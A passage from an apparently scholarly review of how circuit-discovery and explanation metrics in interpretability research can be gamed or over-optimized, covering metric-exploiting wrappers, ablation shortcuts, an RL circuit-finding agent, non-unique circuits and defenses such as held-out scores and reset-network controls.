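Selection still helps here, and a larger search finds a better candidate, but the winner's true lead is only half its apparent lead. If the two variances differ, the true lead is the apparent lead multiplied by the score's reliability.

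Noise of this size also produces many apparent rank reversals. When two candidates are picked at random, the one with the higher score is actually worse a quarter of the time. Two scores that measure the same quality with independent noise rank a third of all pairs in opposite orders.

A larger search can pick a worse winner when some candidates game the score. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the score and gains 10 extra points. A search over 100 candidates usually includes no such candidate, and the winner's expected lead in true quality is about 1.6. A search over 10,000 includes about ten, one of them almost certainly wins, and the expected lead falls to about 1.1. Scoring the winner again on new data corrects for noise but doesn't reveal the exploit, which raises the new score just as much.

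### Higher scores for the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built an exploit for scores that evaluate explanations, where an explanation highlights the words behind a text classifier's decision. One standard score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. Another score, sufficiency, is the model's confidence on the highlighted words alone minus its confidence on the full text.

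Both scores run the model on fragments that look unlike normal text. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognize such fragments and wrapped it around the classifier. On a normal review, the wrapper passes on the classifier's own answer. On a review without its highlighted words it reports a confidence of 0, and on the highlighted words alone it reports 1. These are the comprehensiveness scores on film reviews:

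| Explanation method | Ordinary model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The wrapper left the classifier's F1 on normal reviews at 92.4 and didn't change the explanations for them. Yet random highlighting with the wrapper scored higher than every real method without it. The wrapper also reversed the order of the three real methods, although two of them ended only 0.01 apart. With the wrapper, a method's score depends largely on how well the detector recognizes its fragments, which doesn't measure how good its explanations are.

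The wrapper comes close to the maximum. If the model's confidence on the full text is $c$, comprehensiveness can't exceed $c$ and sufficiency can't exceed $1-c$, so their sum can't exceed 1. On film reviews the sum averaged 0.14 before and 0.78 after. On a second dataset of yes-or-no questions, it rose from 0.05 to 0.88. (The published results for random words are identical on both datasets, so one set may be a copying error.)

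The EVAL-X benchmark is meant to prevent this by scoring explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked text. But an explanation can still encode the answer, for example by highlighting a period for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. Hsia and colleagues report two encoding schemes that get the best possible EVAL-X scores.

The wrapper attack needs control over the model, so someone who searches for circuits in a fixed model can't use it. But ablation has a similar weakness, since it also tests the model in states it may never reach in normal use.

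### Can the best-scoring explanation define a good one?

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, draw the opposite lesson from the same two scores. They argue that researchers who accept a score as the measure of a good explanation should search for the explanation that maximizes it, instead of inventing other methods and hoping they score well.

Their search ranks a sentence's words from most to least important, one word at a time, and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It optimizes a version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that averages over every number of removed or inserted words. On a sentiment classifier, its rankings scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random rankings.

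Explanations found by optimizing one score may fail on others. Zhou and Shah found that theirs did well on most scores the search did not optimize, but scored worse than random explanations on one. The search may have overfitted, or that score may be a poor one. They found no strong evidence that the search exploited the classifier, and its explanations were competitive in tests where the researchers knew the right answer.

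Zhou and Shah's theorem guarantees that some scores will disagree. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in the prediction. It gets the best possible result on two of the other scores, because they measure that same change, but it reached only 0.469 on the target score. They add that for any method, one can construct a score that ranks it first by measuring closeness to that method's output, so a first place is meaningful only if there are good reasons for choosing the score.

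These results are compatible with the wrapper attack. Hsia and colleagues changed the model and kept the explanations, while Zhou and Shah did the reverse. A score can be useful for comparing explanations of an ordinary classifier and still fail when someone designs a classifier to beat it. The size of the search space also matters. The sentences averaged 19 words, whereas GPT-2 small has over 32,000 edges, so a circuit search has far more room to find exploits.

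Some evidence suggests that Goodhart's law also applies when nobody deliberately attacks the score. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied a leaderboard for systems that answer questions and select the sentences that support the answer. Crowdworkers rated ten submitted systems. Across successive 12-month windows, the correlation between the leaderboard score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to negative. This is weak evidence because the ten systems were spread over several windows. Later systems may also have had more similar scores, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had over-optimized the score.

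### Exploits in circuit searches

A circuit search can exploit its score even when nobody intends it to. When Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits with a high logit difference on IOI, some small circuits scored above 15, although the full model scored 4.11. Penalizing circuits for exceeding the full model's score removes this exploit.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a less obvious case, a three-edge circuit that solves 86.7% of IOI prompts under zero ablation. The path runs from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head 10.7, then to the output. But head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the full model.

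Zero ablation probably creates a shortcut. The head receives only the content to pass on, and the inputs that determine where it attends are zero, so it should attend equally to every earlier word. If it still lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, because "John" occurs twice, and "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. The paper doesn't offer this explanation, but checking the head's attention inside the three-edge circuit would test it. If it is right, the circuit reaches the correct answer in a way that the full model doesn't.

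Conmy and colleagues tested for exploits more directly by running their searches on a network that lacks the behavior being studied. They took a small model that continues repeated text and shuffled the weights within its attention heads and the biases of any MLPs. This "reset network" keeps properties such as the average size of the activations. They then searched it for circuits whose output had a low KL divergence from the trained model's output.

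All the methods got much lower divergences on the trained network than on the reset one, so their results depend at least partly on what the model has learned. But HISP and subnetwork probing with zero ablation also made progress on the reset network, and subnetwork probing with corrupted prompts made some. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

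This is a good reason to be careful with those methods' scores, but it doesn't show that the circuits they find in trained models are false. A subgraph of the reset network might reduce the divergence just by making predictions less extreme, without imitating the behavior. It would be useful to report each method's improvement on the trained network minus its improvement on the reset one, much like selectivity for probes.

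### An agent rewarded for finding circuits

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that searches for circuits in GPT-2 small. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step it can remove up to 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\right) - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

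where $k$ is the number of edges left and $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness. Here $f$ is 1 minus the circuit's KL divergence as a share of the fully ablated model's. The target $\tau$ is slightly below the faithfulness of the original 3,000 edges. The weight $\lambda$ is large compared with $w$, so removing edges pays only while faithfulness stays near the target. The reward also gives no bonus for exceeding the target, and overshooting the logit difference raises the KL divergence, so the agent has no reason to overshoot.

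Khadka trained one agent on 12 versions of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, then applied it to seven new behaviors. Without further training, its circuits had a faithfulness of 0.997 for gendered pronouns and 0.826 for a simple syllogism. A short round of extra training raised the syllogism circuit's faithfulness to 0.920 and cut the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290.

Because an agent might exploit its reward, Khadka ran three further checks on the circuits for the new behaviors:

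- Six of the behaviors had components that earlier researchers had identified. The agent's circuits contained 42 of these 44 components.
- Ablating the circuit reduced the rest of the model to a faithfulness between −0.05 and 0.04.
- Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00.

These results are consistent with real mechanisms, but the checks are easy to pass. The full model would also contain all 44 components. A random set of 628 edges, the size of the first pronoun circuit, would touch nearly every known component, because its 1,256 endpoints average about eight for each of the 158 nodes. The recovery rate would be more informative if reported with the number of other components in the circuit. Ablating a circuit can destroy the behavior because a few of its edges are crucial, even if many others are useless. A comparison faithfulness of 0.00 is also easy to beat.

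The agent started from EAP-IG's ranking of edges. On nine of ten behaviors, its circuit was at least as faithful as one made of the same number of top-ranked edges. Between 30% and 50% of the agent's edges were outside that top-ranked set, and deleting them reduced faithfulness on nine behaviors, so the agent learned something beyond the ranking.

However, selection may inflate Khadka's scores, which come from the most faithful of sixteen attempts. The best of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With only 20 prompt pairs per behavior, part of the selected attempt's high score could be luck.

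The agent also didn't win on its own objective. ACDC found smaller circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 on nine of the ten behaviors. On Greater-Than, for example, ACDC's circuit had 84 edges and the agent's had 464, though the agent's was somewhat more faithful (0.98 against 0.94). On the tenth behavior, naming a country's capital, ACDC reached a faithfulness of only 0.72 and the agent reached 0.89. The agent's advantage is that its procedure carries over to new behaviors, and its results are little evidence of what a much stronger optimizer would find.

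### Many circuits with a perfect score

Even a perfect optimizer may find many circuits that tie for the best score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

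They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. XOR can be "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A", and a network's activations may fit either description. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent readings each, about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that match them. This gave another 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

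When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

Counts like these can exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because a circuit counts as new if it adds a neuron that makes no difference. The test for circuits is also lenient, since a circuit only has to produce the right answer to pass. But Méloux and colleagues consider most of the explanations incompatible, and the two descriptions of XOR do differ on the intermediate steps.

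*All Circuits Lead to Rome* found something similar in GPT-2 small, using a search that penalized reusing edges from an earlier circuit. The search produced two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both had 100% accuracy but shared only 96 edges. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. If the first circuit were the reference, a method that returned the second would recover 8% of the reference edges. With the circuits swapped, the figure would be 7%. If two methods each returned one of these circuits, the choice of reference would decide which method ranked higher, even though the circuits are equally accurate.

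Fewer circuits satisfy a stricter score. In the paper's Edge Pruning runs on IOI with different random seeds, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 when the search optimized only the choice between the two names, and 0.34 when it matched the model's whole output distribution by KL divergence. Some of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from scoring circuits on too little of the model's output. But 0.34 is still far from 1, and the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also differed even though their search used KL divergence.

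Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a model may accept any explanation that lets them do so. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. But a perfect score isn't enough to show that the model computes XOR in one particular way if another circuit with a different interpretation also scores perfectly.

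### The case for optimizing faithfulness

The best evidence that optimizing faithfulness recovers mechanisms comes from methods that also do well on planted circuits, because the search doesn't use the planted answer. EAP-IG usually beat EAP on faithfulness and clearly beat it on InterpBench's planted circuits. Edge-level subnetwork probing, which directly optimizes its output measure, also did well on those circuits. This agreement would be unexpected if optimizing faithfulness mostly gamed the score instead of finding the mechanism.

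The evidence is weaker for high-scoring circuits. InterpBench's training favors searches that use resample ablation, and in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* EAP-IG's circuits matched the model's answers at least as often as the planted circuits did. Once a circuit scores as well as the true one, a higher score can't bring it closer to the true circuit. Faithfulness therefore seems much more useful for rejecting poor circuits than for choosing among very good ones.

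### Defenses and their limits

A separate test set protects against overfitting to prompts. Li and Subramani, for example, found circuits on 1,000 prompts and measured the effects of ablation on 200 others. They also kept only components that appeared in a minimum share of the single-prompt circuits, which limits the influence of any one prompt. But a test set with the same mix of prompts can't show whether the model handles them all the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that the usual searches average over the prompts and return one circuit even if the model uses several.

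Hidden test sets are a stronger safeguard because entrants can't tune their methods on them, but they don't prevent gaming. For example, MAttr's large lead in CPR on MIB's hidden test set came with heavy overshooting. Testing on new prompts also doesn't detect overfitting to an ablation, so the test has to use a different ablation as well.

Random controls reveal methods that score well regardless of what the model has learned. A reset network is a stronger control than a random circuit of equal size, because the method searches the reset network as thoroughly as the real one.

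Another defense is to keep one score out of the search and use it only at the end. This works best if that score and the optimized one have different weaknesses. For a search that optimized KL divergence, recovery of a planted circuit is a good check, but KL divergence on new prompts is a poor one. The protection weakens with repeated use, because researchers who try 20 versions of a method and publish the one with the best final score have optimized that score too.

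Reporting several scores makes it harder to hide a weakness. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the six tests in CircuitKIT:

- replacing activations outside the circuit with ones from corrupted prompts
- removing everything outside the circuit by zero or mean ablation
- repeating the search on new samples of prompts
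- rewording or otherwise changing the prompts
- comparing the circuit with random circuits and with components chosen by the size of their weights
- applying the circuit to a related task

Leaving out ties, the first two tests order five of 12 pairs of methods differently on IOI, though one of those five depends on a gap of 0.011. EAP-GP scored only 0.217 with zero ablation but a perfect 1.000 with corrupted prompts. Seth and colleagues say they don't intend to establish a universal ranking.

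A panel of six scores also gives researchers six chances to find one that favors their method. If six equally good methods competed on six independent scores, a given method would come first on at least one score 67% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by naming the main score before they run the comparison and reporting the other five regardless of the results.
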